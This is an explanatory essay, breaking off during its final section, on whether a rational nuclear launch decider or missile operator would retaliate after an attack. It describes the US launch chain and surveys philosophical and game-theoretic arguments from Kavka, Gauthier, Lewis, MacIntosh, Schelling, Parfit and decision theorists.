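# Would a rational launch officer retaliate, and would certain retaliation require brainwashed operators?

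## The claim, the counter-claim and the people in a launch chain

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Suppose the threat fails. Warheads have landed, millions of people are dead, and the country that made the threat still has missiles it can launch. Firing them will not undo the attack or bring anyone back. Someone must now decide whether to fire, and if the order is given, others must carry it out or refuse.

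One side claims that a rational person holding the launch key would refuse to retaliate, because retaliation kills more people and gains nothing. The other side replies that a country which wants its retaliation to be certain must then brainwash the people at the keys, so that they fire without thinking. The other side thus accepts that thinking people would refuse, and draws a conclusion about how to run a missile force instead of rebutting the claim.

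Between them the two positions make four assertions, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

1. A rational decider (the person with authority to order nuclear use, usually a head of state or government) would refuse to retaliate.
2. A rational operator (a crew member who authenticates a launch order and carries it out) would refuse to retaliate.
3. Retaliation is therefore sure only if the state removes human judgement from the process.
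4. Removing human judgement requires brainwashing.

People often treat the person who decides to launch and the person who carries out the order as a single "person with the key". The two have different powers and information, so a remedy for one may not affect the other. For example, perfectly obedient crews cannot ensure retaliation if the president never gives the order. The conclusion that certain retaliation requires brainwashing also needs more support than it usually gets, because real presidents and lieutenants may not behave like the rational person in the argument. A state could also remove human judgement from the process by building a machine that fires on its own, and then nobody would need to be brainwashed.

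### What the terms mean

An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1964 described military deterrence as discouraging an enemy from acting by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. The essay cited President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which called for enough forces to survive a first strike and still inflict "unacceptable losses". A nuclear strike in response to a nuclear attack is called a second strike, or retaliation. When both sides can do unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike, each has what a letter in the journal Inference calls an assured destruction capability. All of this concerns what the surviving weapons could do, not whether anyone would use them. The 1964 essay suggested that ambiguity about a state's intentions might deter almost as well as an iron-clad guarantee. If so, a state may not need certain retaliation to deter an attack.

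Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Precommitment means acting in advance to make a later change of mind impossible or more damaging. A leader can make backing down more damaging by announcing a threat in public, or remove the choice by installing an automatic launcher.

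"Rational" here means instrumentally rational, or choosing what best serves one's own ends, whatever they are. A rational person in this sense need not be gentle or selfish. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, argued that a credible promise to retaliate for a strategic nuclear attack is not especially hard to make, because vengeance alone is a powerful motive. A president who wants revenge serves his own ends by ordering it. The essay *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* argues that a community of rational people could produce soldiers willing to die for it. Those soldiers still have a community to defend, though, and the launch officer in the dispute may not. So the claim needs a premise about what the person at the key wants, usually that he cares about human lives and gives no weight to revenge. Even with that premise, there is still the problem of whether such a person could sincerely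 intend beforehand to retaliate. The philosopher Gregory Kavka built his paradoxes of deterrence on this problem.

The Naval Institute essay also denied that any wholly "rational" man exists. This does not refute the claim, which concerns an ideal agent, but it means that a proof about such an agent is not enough to predict what an officer in a bunker will do.

### From warning to key turn

The best-documented launch chain is that of the United States' land-based missile force, in which two-officer crews in buried launch centres control Minuteman III missiles in underground silos. The chain has five stages. Someone can refuse at each stage, but the effect of a refusal differs greatly from one stage to the next.

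The first stage is warning. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground radars can detect the missile about ten minutes into its flight. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how staff compare two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. The resulting assessment combines sensor data with the judgement of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack. So a person can stop the process at this stage by concluding that the attack is not real.

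The president alone then makes the decision. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated some of this power in advance to military commanders, so a general might have made the decision, but the government rolled back the practice at the end of the Cold War. Today the president confers with senior officials, hears the options and may choose one, ask for another or do nothing. His advisers can argue with him but cannot overrule him. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

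The president is formally free to refuse, but in practice he would be under strong pressure to launch. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018), a former launch officer, called the procedure for a second strike a "prepared script", with everyone in the chain expecting the president to authorise a response at once. He wrote that the briefing on options might shrink to thirty seconds and deliberation to six minutes. He also quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, who described a system built "to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

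The dispute opens with the warheads having already landed, but the procedure that Blair and Butler described pushes the president to act before then. Official policy does allow the president to wait. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, since enough of the force would survive to strike back later.

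If the president decides to fire, he identifies himself with a code printed on a card, and the Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a coded order of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle estimates that this takes about a minute. The senior officer on duty can ask questions and must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces), told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine officers simply complying with an illegal one. But he was thinking of a president who calls unprompted. If missiles were already in the air, officers would have much less to question and less time to question it. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to a refusal. Blair noted that the crews receive the order directly, at the same moment as the head of Strategic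 Command, so any attempt by him to cancel it would almost certainly come too late.

The crew's first task is to authenticate the order. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled a night during the Cold War when he and his crewmate, on alert underground in Montana, received an emergency message from the Pentagon telling them to prepare to fire. They opened their safe, took out the launch keys and authentication codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs. In the current procedure, the crew compares the codes in the order with codes from the safe. A match shows that the order came through the proper channel, but not that an attack has taken place or that the order is lawful. Knight-Boyle stresses that officers in a bunker have effectively no context to judge either, so they must trust that the people above them did their jobs.

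An operator can decline to launch but cannot start a launch without an order. According to War on the Rocks, crews hold the keys but lack the unlock codes until an order supplies them.

Then the crew turns its keys. The National Park Service's *Missileers*, a history of the Cold War crews, describes two locks too far apart for one person to work both. A successful turn counts as one "vote", and a launch requires votes from two crews. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five crews, so in Knight-Boyle's example, six officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead.

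That example depends on how the six refusers are spread across the crews. If they make up three whole crews, the two remaining crews can still launch the missiles. But both members of a crew must turn their keys, so four refusers in four different crews would leave only one crew able to vote, and the squadron's launch centres could not fire. Even then, the missiles can accept launch commands by radio from an aircraft, according to *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer. Wiese also reports that several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. A lone operator in this force who refuses to turn his key therefore probably changes nothing beyond his own part in the launch.

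A single refusal could matter more on a submarine than in the silo force. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch at sea requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If all four really are indispensable, any one of them could hold up that boat's missiles, at least for a while. The voting arrangement that makes a refusal so ineffective applies to the silos, which are the part of the arsenal least likely to survive a first strike. Submarines at sea are much less vulnerable, so they might do most of the retaliating if the president waited until after the attack, as the dispute imagines.

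### Three reasons for refusing

A launch agent, meaning anyone whose choice is needed for a weapon to be fired, might refuse because the strike would serve no purpose. This is the reason in the original claim, and whether it holds depends on the facts. A strike could still have a purpose after deterrence has failed, for instance if it destroyed missiles the enemy had not yet launched. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, gave Knight-Boyle the example of an option that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million American ones. He considered it legally proportionate, provided planners could demonstrate that effect.

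Someone might agree that Weaver's strike would work and still refuse to kill 7 million civilians because he thinks it is wrong or, in some cases, illegal. A leader with no scruples could also decline to retaliate, because he saw nothing in it for himself.

The remaining reason to hold back is doubt about whether the alarm is real or the order is genuine. An officer who holds back for this reason has not rejected retaliation, and may be ready to fire once he is convinced. Doubt is strongest under launch on warning, when the only evidence is on a screen. Most of it disappears once cities have been hit, though the attacker's identity might still be uncertain.

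This confusion arose in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), where readers discussed Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite report of incoming American missiles to be false. One reader worried that praising "non-retaliators" like Petrov weakens deterrence. Another replied that people praise Petrov for correctly inferring that a report of only five missiles pointed to a malfunction, and guessed that he would have retaliated if the screen had shown the hundreds that a real attack would involve. That guess can't be tested, but the correction is sound, because an officer who disbelieves an alarm gives no evidence about what he would do if he believed it.

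An argument based on one of these reasons has to keep to it throughout. A case of doubt cannot show that rational people find retaliation pointless, and proving retaliation pointless does not make it wrong.

### Two senses of "brainwashing"

The counter-claim has a similar weakness in the word "brainwashing". Strictly, brainwashing means replacing a person's judgement by coercive means, but people also use the word loosely for any training that discourages questions. The loose sense covers much ordinary military instruction and could even be stretched to include fire drills. Evidence that missile crews rehearse until the response is habitual would show brainwashing only in the loose sense. Showing it in the strict sense would also require evidence of coercion and of a crew member who had lost the capacity to judge.

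Selection isn't brainwashing in either the strict or the loose sense, because an air force can screen out candidates who seem unlikely to turn a key without changing how anyone thinks. The National Park Service quotes a 1963 *Saturday Evening Post* article saying that the Minuteman force wanted officers who were "reliable, stable, intelligent" and certain to fire in the chaos of nuclear war, "and not before". That last condition is compatible with the loose sense but fits poorly with the strict one, because an officer without judgement would be a poor safeguard against firing too soon.

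## The argument that a rational agent would not retaliate

People who think a rational decider would refuse to retaliate usually argue by backward induction, a game theory method that starts with the last decision in a sequence and works back to the first. Their premise about the last decision dates back to at least the 1950s, when, according to Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, an influential school of strategists conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational.

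Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, set out the argument with two nuclear-armed nations, A and B. B would like to attack A, but only if A would not retaliate. A wants above all to avoid an attack, but if attacked, it would rather do nothing than retaliate, because retaliating would leave it worse off. Both nations are rational, and B knows A's preferences.

The argument works backward from the last decision, when B has attacked and A must choose between silence and retaliation. A is rational and prefers silence, so A stays silent. B knows that A is rational and can work this out before attacking, so A's threat gives B no reason to hold back.

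### The payoffs

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the defender's payoff is 0 if it is not attacked, −100 if it is attacked and does not retaliate, and −110 if it is attacked and retaliates. The extra loss of 10 represents everything the defender dislikes about retaliating, such as the deaths of foreign civilians, fallout or a further strike on its own survivors. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, ranks the three outcomes in the same order for a leader who counts the harm to all parties.

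Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 0.5 if the rival knows that the defender won't retaliate, and 0.05 if the rival knows that the defender will. Vorobej's B would certainly attack a defender unwilling to retaliate, but the first chance is only 0.5 here because the rival may not want to attack anyone. The second is above zero because accidents or reckless leaders could still lead to an attack.

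| What the rival believes | What the defender would do | Chance of attack | Payoff after an attack | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender will stay silent | Stay silent | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| The defender will retaliate | Retaliate | 0.05 | −110 | −5.5 |
| The defender will retaliate | Stay silent (a successful bluff) | 0.05 | −100 | −5 |

Before any attack, the defender's expected loss is 5.5 if it is willing to retaliate and 50 if it is not. After an attack, not retaliating is better by 10, even though the defender's preferences have not changed.

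The conflict does not depend on these exact numbers. Willingness would still be slightly better if it cut the chance of attack only from 50% to 45%. If it cut the chance to 5%, as in the table, willingness would still be better even if retaliation added almost 900 to the damage instead of 10.

A successful bluff gives the defender the best result. If bluffing were reliable, there would be no puzzle, because a rational defender would threaten to retaliate and then do nothing if attacked. But if the rival sees through the bluff, the chance of attack returns to 0.5, and the defender's expected payoff is 45 lower than with a successful bluff. The expected payoff from a sincere threat is only 0.5 lower. With these payoffs, a defender who puts the risk of exposure above about 1 in 90 does better to threaten sincerely.

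All of these payoffs belong to a decider, whose order settles whether the missiles are launched. They fit an operator badly. If a silo officer's refusal would not affect the launch, the outcome is the same whatever he does, so he is not choosing between −100 and −110. He may still refuse, but he needs a different reason, such as unwillingness to take part in the killing.

### Kavka's second paradox

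The table treats being willing as an option that the defender can simply take up. Kavka doubted that a rational and good person could do so. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, defined a special deterrent situation as one in which an agent reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to form a conditional intention to answer it with a sanction that harms innocent people.
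2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence took place, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

Kavka's later *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* loosens the third condition, requiring that a utilitarian calculation based on the probabilities and amounts of harm substantially favour having the intention. The difference matters for nuclear war, where retaliation might do far more harm than the original attack. If an attack did 100 units of harm and retaliation added 500, the case would fail the 1978 condition. It would pass the later one, because a defender willing to retaliate would expect 30 units of harm and an unwilling one 50.

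The first condition excludes cases where a bluff would be enough. Kavka thought bluffing would usually be promising, so few real situations would qualify. He made exceptions for defenders who lie badly, defenders that are groups with a collective procedure for deciding, and defenders whose rivals are shrewd and know them well. He also noted that writers on strategy often insisted that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really means to retaliate. If they were right, the balance of terror might qualify. The American arrangement makes this hard to judge, because war plans and drills involve thousands of people and could leak, but a president who had privately resolved never to launch would not need to tell anyone.

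Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent in a special deterrent situation cannot intend to apply the sanction, even though the situation calls for that intention. By the fourth condition, the agent has conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction. An agent who does not treat these reasons as conclusive for himself is not morally good, and one who does but is still disposed to apply the sanction is not rational. A rational and morally good agent therefore can't form the intention without ceasing to be rational or good.

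Kavka denied that an agent could form a rational intention to retaliate by swearing to himself that he will. He accepted that the agent could try, and that some unusual people might even produce a disposition to act merely by pledging to. But to intend something rationally, a person has to be moved by his view of the reasons for doing it, and here the reasons for having the intention have nothing to do with reasons for carrying it out. People can sometimes intend things for no reason without being irrational, but not when they recognise strong reasons against the act.

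The paradox makes the original claim more damaging to deterrence. If Kavka is right, a rational and good president would refuse to retaliate after an attack and could not sincerely threaten to beforehand, and a rival who knew the president's character would know this. Kavka allowed that a vengeful person could easily form the intention to retaliate, and he concluded that a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself so that he could too.

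His proof depends on moral reasons, but a similar argument works for an agent who cares only about his own ends. Such an agent has a decisive reason not to retaliate, because retaliating would leave him at −110 instead of −100. This reason takes the place of the conclusive moral reasons in the proof, so he too seems unable to intend to retaliate.

### If the intention is rational, is the act?

Those who reply to this argument disagree about whether it is one question or two to ask if making a threat is rational and if carrying it out is. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) placed Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis among those who treat these as logically independent questions. He placed himself and David Gauthier, a philosopher who worked on rational choice and morality, among those who do not. Gauthier held that someone who has shown that a threat is rational needs no separate argument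 for carrying it out.

Gauthier defended the rationality of retaliation in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), intending to retaliate is rational because it serves the defender's ends, reducing the loss from 50 to 5.5. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliation must be rational too, even though, taken by itself, it makes things worse.

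Kavka also held that a rational person cannot intend an irrational act. He was sure that retaliation would be irrational, so he inferred that a rational person could not directly form the intention to retaliate. But Gauthier was sure that the intention was rational, and inferred that retaliating was rational too. The principle they shared doesn't settle whose premise is correct.

Gauthier started with the intention because the usual standard of rationality seemed to defeat itself. A person who judges every act by its consequences from that moment on cannot make a credible threat and ends up with −50, while a person who adopts the most useful disposition and then acts on it gets −5.5. If rationality is supposed to serve one's ends, it is hard to see why the first person should count as rational.

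MacIntosh objected that this looks like wishful thinking. Retaliation is not rational just because it would help the defender if it were. He also offered Gauthier a partial defence. Because rationality is about serving one's ends, whether an act is rational might depend on what is useful, even though the truth of a statement does not depend on whether believing it is useful. Even so, a useful intention may require only that the agent will retaliate, not that retaliating is rational. Brams and Kilgour, who analysed deterrence with game theory, likewise thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitments ensured that the threat would be carried out.

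Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same issue without nuclear war. A rich man will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and he is very good at detecting insincerity. The payment doesn't depend on whether you drink, so by morning drinking can only make you ill. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational, so a rational person could not form the intention and collect the money. Gauthier thought that a rational person would drink. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's argument, arguing that an act is not rational just because it was rational to intend it.

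Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, likewise argued that forming the intention to retaliate could be right but that retaliating would still be wrong. Gauthier had objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis answered that his verdicts were consistent because they concerned two separate acts, forming the intention beforehand and firing after the attack. He thought it sad, but not contradictory, that a useful act could later cause a useless one.

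He also raised a difficulty for his own view. Muttering "I shall retaliate" does not create an intention. To form one, a person would have to give himself a new desire that would move him to fire. Firing would then satisfy one of his desires, so it would seem rational after all. Lewis replied that firing would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the implanted desire would clash with everything else the person wanted.

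If Lewis is right, retaliation is irrational, yet a rational person may have good reason to make himself someone who would retaliate. So even if a rational decider would refuse, we can infer little about any particular decider, who may have prepared himself not to be rational when he has to decide. Lewis thought the paradox did not apply to the deterrence his country actually practised, and called the nuclear case "completely bogus". A state might deter by bluffing, by automating its retaliation, or by leaving a rival unsure of what would happen. Retaliation might also serve some real purpose. Any of these would remove the paradox, but each needs to be shown for a given country and attack.

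### Gauthier changes his mind about threats

Ten years later, Gauthier gave up half of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he distinguished an assurance, a promise to return a benefit, from a threat, a promise to do something that would leave the threatener worse off if the other person misbehaves.

Gauthier's example of an assurance involves two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer with the later crop will help with the early harvest only if he expects help with his own. The other farmer is about to retire to Florida and will lose nothing if he breaks his word. Once he has received help, he would do best to leave without returning it. But if he were the kind of person who would do that, his neighbour would know and would not have helped him. Returning the help still leaves him better off than harvesting alone, so Gauthier thought the retiring farmer could rationally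 give his word and keep it.

A failed threat does not pass this test. Suppose the defender threatens to retaliate, and the rival attacks anyway. If the defender carries out the threat, it gets −110. If it had never made the threat, it would have got −100 at worst, and 0 if no attack had come. So the defender can't justify retaliating on the grounds that making and keeping the threat has left it better off. Gauthier concluded that carrying out such a threat is irrational, and that a rational agent cannot sincerely make it. He acknowledged that if this was correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

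His reason was that the agent makes the threat believing that it is her best course of action, and the attack shows her that it was not, even if the odds had favoured it. The farmer who receives help, in contrast, has learned that his assurance worked. Gauthier likewise still thought that a rational person should drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle, because a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither.

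The new rule also blocks some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. His expected benefit from mutual help is 6.4, so he would like to make the deal. But if he is unlucky, returning the help leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so under the new rule he should break his word. The neighbour will accept only an unconditional assurance, which a rational farmer cannot sincerely give, so both lose a deal that each expected to profit from.

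Gauthier softened the rule by letting agents judge a general policy instead of a single threat. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money in one price war and still be better off than it would have been without the policy. He refused to extend this to threats that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out, because the harm would outweigh everything the policy had gained: "A rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat." A defender of deterrence could question that if the threat had given a country generations of peace and the country would otherwise have been destroyed at the start. Gauthier's exclusion is easiest to defend when retaliation itself would cause the disaster, for example by provoking a second attack on the survivors.

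### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh argued that neither of Gauthier's theories justifies retaliation. In 1984 Gauthier judged an act by whether it expressed a beneficial disposition. A disposition to retaliate is beneficial before an attack, but once the attack has happened it is better to be disposed to hold fire, and the defender still has time to adopt that disposition before the final decision. So even by Gauthier's standard, a rational defender would change disposition and hold fire. The rival can foresee this and will not be deterred. Vorobej had made the same objection.

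MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and he thinks it affects the 1994 theory too. Once the neighbour has helped, the most advantageous intention is to go to Florida. In both theories, the agent's underlying desires stay the same but make different intentions advantageous at different times.

Gauthier might answer that the disposition must be one the agent can't drop. In 1991 MacIntosh compared such a disposition to a doomsday machine inside a person's head. It would avoid the reversion problem, because no later decision could stop it. But he doubted that the retaliation would be a rational choice the person made after the attack. He imagined a poisoner who regrets his act after his victim has drunk the soup, when there is no antidote. The poisoner killed freely, but not by any choice he made after the soup was drunk. Similarly, a defender with an unstoppable disposition made its choice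 before the attack, so its retaliation would not show that a person free to reconsider would retaliate.

MacIntosh raised a further objection in 2013, starting with the 1994 theory. Under that theory, a person can't directly form the intention to retaliate, but he could arrange for someone to brainwash him into wanting to. The theory requires this arrangement because it would serve his present ends, but the arrangement would also give him an intention that is irrational under the theory. MacIntosh concluded that the theory both requires and forbids the same step. He found the same conflict in the standard view that Gauthier had set out to replace, and in the 1984 theory, where reversion also makes retaliation irrational.

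He also thought that Gauthier's change of mind would leave a defender worse off. In the worked example, a willing defender has an expected loss of 5.5, with 5 coming from the attack itself and 0.5 from retaliating. A defender who follows the 1994 rule avoids the 0.5, but her expected loss from attack rises from 5 to 50. A defender who still reasoned as Gauthier did in 1984 could add that a failed threat does not prove she misjudged the odds, since a threat that was likely to work can still fail.

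MacIntosh's own answer is that a rational defender should change what it wants. A defender who wants to minimise harm should come to want this only as long as no attack comes, and to want most of all to retaliate if one does. This change serves the original desire because it makes an attack unlikely. If an attack comes anyway, retaliating serves the new desire, and the defender no longer has the old desire that would have been a reason to hold fire. Lewis would object that the new desire clashes with the defender's other desires. MacIntosh replied that the defender must revise its whole set of preferences and not just add one. Whether a real person could do this is a psychological question, but a person who did would no longer be the agent in Vorobej's argument, who prefers not to retaliate after an attack.

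### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Other theorists have kept the idea that a rational agent should judge whole plans, and applied it even to threats that have failed. Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even when another act, considered alone, would later look better.

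Backward induction assumes that the rational choice at a late stage is whatever would be rational if the sequence had started there. Decision theorists call this assumption separability, and McClennen rejected it. Without separability, comparing −110 with −100 does not settle the defender's last choice, because the defender reached that point by following a plan. A resolute defender who chose a plan to retaliate because its expected loss was 5.5 instead of 50 would fire.

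Critics ask why a plan should still bind someone after its purpose has gone. Resolute choice is most convincing in cases like the harvest, where keeping to the plan leaves a person better off than having no plan. Keeping to the plan does not leave the resolute retaliator better off in this way, so he can say only that his plan was a good one when he made it.

Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats keeping the commitment as part of being rational. An updateless agent considers every possible policy, where a policy specifies what to do in response to each thing the agent might observe. It follows the policy with the best expected result, as judged before it has observed anything. In the worked example, the agent compares −5.5 with −50 and chooses to be willing to retaliate. If an attack comes, it retaliates. It does not recalculate from −100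 and −110, because it never judges the act separately from the policy.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, usually leads to the same result for a different reason. The agent treats its choice as the output of a reasoning procedure, and supposes that anyone who predicts it accurately has in effect run the same procedure. If the rival decided whether to attack by predicting the defender, that decision depended on the procedure's output, even though the defender chooses later. Had the output been not to retaliate, the rival would have predicted that and been more likely to attack.

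Neither theory commits the agent to answering every attack. Willingness to retaliate deters only a rival who takes it into account, and it does nothing to prevent an accidental launch. A defender who could tell deliberate attacks from accidental ones should plan to retaliate only against deliberate ones. If deterrence works well, many of the attacks that still happen may be accidents, so an updateless president might often have good reason not to retaliate. But a rival who knew of this plan would try to make a deliberate attack look accidental.

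The theories also don't clearly settle the question when the rival chooses policies in the same way. Suppose the rival commits to ignoring threats, so that the chance of attack stays at 0.5 whatever the defender does. The defender's expected loss is then 55 if it is willing to retaliate and 50 if it is not, so it should give up the threat. The result depends on which side's policy responds to the other's. Gauthier noticed a version of this problem in 1994, when he wrote that a rational person might adopt a policy of resisting threats, and that threats might prove altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people.

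Critics object more basically that an agent who follows a policy in this way can knowingly harm himself for nothing. In William MacAskill's 2019 example, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the left one sets off a bomb that he can see, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who almost never errs put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that he would take the right one. Under functional decision theory, he should take the left box and die, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb there and so save $100. MacAskill thought this plainly wrong for someone who can see the bomb. A defender who retaliates after deterrence has failed is in a similar position, since it knows that its threat did not work and that firing will make things worse.

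Defenders of functional decision theory reply that such agents would almost never encounter the bomb, and would do better on average across all the situations they might face. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the theory in 2018, did not accept that this settled what a person should do in his actual situation. He also pointed out that an ordinary decision-maker with a vengeful streak would rarely face blackmail either. His threats would be credible without a new theory of rationality, because he would want to carry them out.

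### An agent who prefers to retaliate

The political scientist Frank Zagare made that kind of preference central to perfect deterrence theory, much of which he developed with Marc Kilgour. Many earlier theorists had modelled nuclear crises as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If nuclear war is the worst outcome for both states, a rational state facing an attack will always give way at the last moment, so rational players can reach a war only by mistake. Zagare objected to building into the model the assumption that both states rank war last. In his theory, a threat is credible when the state making it would rather carry it out than submit, and states may differ in whether they have that preference.

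This argument depends on the defender preferring not to retaliate after an attack. If retaliation in the worked example were worth −90 instead of −110, with everything else unchanged, the defender would prefer to retaliate. By backward induction, the rival would foresee this and hold back if it would lose more from retaliation than it gained from the attack. The defender's expected loss from being willing to retaliate would fall to 4.5. The defender would need no special disposition, and Kavka's paradox would not arise as long as the defender saw no conclusive reason against firing.

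For a defender who starts at −110, retaliation is rational only if it brings benefits worth more than 10. It might destroy missiles that the enemy has not yet fired, or prevent the enemy from occupying what is left of the country. In his own example, Kavka granted that retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but he judged that the deaths of many millions of innocent people outweighed these gains. A vengeful leader, or one who cared little about foreign civilians, could weigh them differently without making a mistake in instrumental reasoning.

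The threat of retaliation can also deter a rival that doesn't know whether the leader it faces would retaliate. Suppose the rival would gain 10 from an attack that went unanswered and lose 90 from one that brought retaliation. It should then expect to lose by attacking whenever the chance of retaliation exceeds 10%, so the threat might still deter it even if most leaders would prefer not to retaliate.

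Zagare's point applies most easily to a limited attack, after which a surviving government still has something to lose by submitting. In the disputed scenario, with millions dead and perhaps no working state, what retaliation would protect is harder to identify, and the preference for it may have to come from revenge or duty. Backward induction shows only that a rational decider will act on their preference after an attack, whether that is to retaliate or to hold fire, so it can't rule those motives out.

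## Whether sure retaliation needs an operator without judgement

An operator who prefers to retaliate can think clearly and still fire, so the counter-claim that only someone who can't think would fire doesn't follow from the premise that a rational agent would refuse. Strategists and philosophers have described several ways to make retaliation likely, and most of them leave the operator able to think. The counter-claim also rests on the assumption that retaliation has to be certain, which is doubtful.

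### Giving the decision to someone willing

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) observed that someone who would shrink from carrying out a threat can hand the decision to someone who would not. Extortionists use thugs and sadists this way, and a government can openly give authority to "a military commander of known motivation". He also mentioned a proposal to give European governments nuclear weapons. Its supporters argued that a rival might expect those governments to hesitate less than the United States would.

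He gave a numerical example in which a rival moves first and a player responds. Applied to this dispute, the rival attacks or holds back, and the player then stands firm or gives way. After an attack, the player gets 0 for standing firm and 1 for giving way, so he would give way. The rival foresees this and attacks, and the player ends up with 1. But if the player irrevocably hands his response to a third party who would get 1 for standing firm after an attack and 0 for giving way, the rival foresees that the third party will stand firm and holds back. The player then gets 5, and keeps 3 even if he has to pay the third party 2.

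The third party in this example reasons as well as anyone else and stands firm because he prefers to. Schelling added that choosing irrational agents may also be rational, but the agent in his example doesn't have to be irrational. Delegation hands the decision to another person, who still uses his own judgement.

Delegation can work in the nuclear case only if it transfers the president's own decision. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) suggests that a civilian government might give control of nuclear weapons to its military, which may be quicker to use them because it has a clear mission and is less exposed to political debate. He reports that France considered this idea for a long time. But delegation reduces a government's flexibility and can backfire, and a rival may not believe in it. For example, a ruler used to totalitarian government may refuse to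 believe that Congress constrains a president.

Operators may also have reasons of their own to fire. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis argued that after a large attack nobody could know that a counterattack would be useless. The president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy those missiles or stop the war, though it might also provoke a further attack. The crews would know even less, but they would know that their orders came from someone who shared most of their aims and was probably better informed. Obeying would also be their only hope of acting together. Lewis concluded that they would be right to fire, as far as any choice could be right in that situation.

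Lewis's argument requires the crews to trust the president and to be unsure whether the strike would achieve anything. He accepted that an all-out retaliatory salvo could be nothing but vengeance, so an operator who was certain he was taking part in one would lose this reason to obey. An operator without that certainty could think the matter through and still turn his key.

### Making oneself irrational

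In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could give the police his car's number. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

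So the man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee before the police arrive.

The man is rational to take the drug, although he acts irrationally under its influence. He temporarily loses his judgement, which the counter-claim says an operator must lack. But the drug protects him by leaving him unable to respond to the robber's threat, not by making him carry out a threat of his own. Schelling had noted that destroying one's own rationality could serve either purpose, but Parfit's case illustrates only protection.

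A missile crew on this drug might retaliate, but it might equally fire before any attack or be unable to carry out the launch. Crews also have to authenticate the order, so a state that wanted sure retaliation would need people who were competent at everything except deciding whether to fire. Parfit also admitted that the drugged man might harm his own family, but thought the risk small because the man had no gun, a reason that does not apply to a crew in control of missiles.

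### Corrupting oneself

Kavka's third paradox of deterrence is that in some situations it would be right for a rational and morally good person to try to corrupt himself. Such a person can't form the intention to retaliate just by making a pledge to himself, so he has to start a process, such as re-education, that he expects to change his values until he can. Kavka compared him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up other people's habits.

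Afterwards the person would weigh some reasons very wrongly. He might care more about retribution than about the lives of innocent people. But he would still weigh reasons and act on the result, so the process would change his judgement rather than remove it. Kavka also considered whether the person could make himself irrational instead, but thought this less likely to work than changing his moral beliefs.

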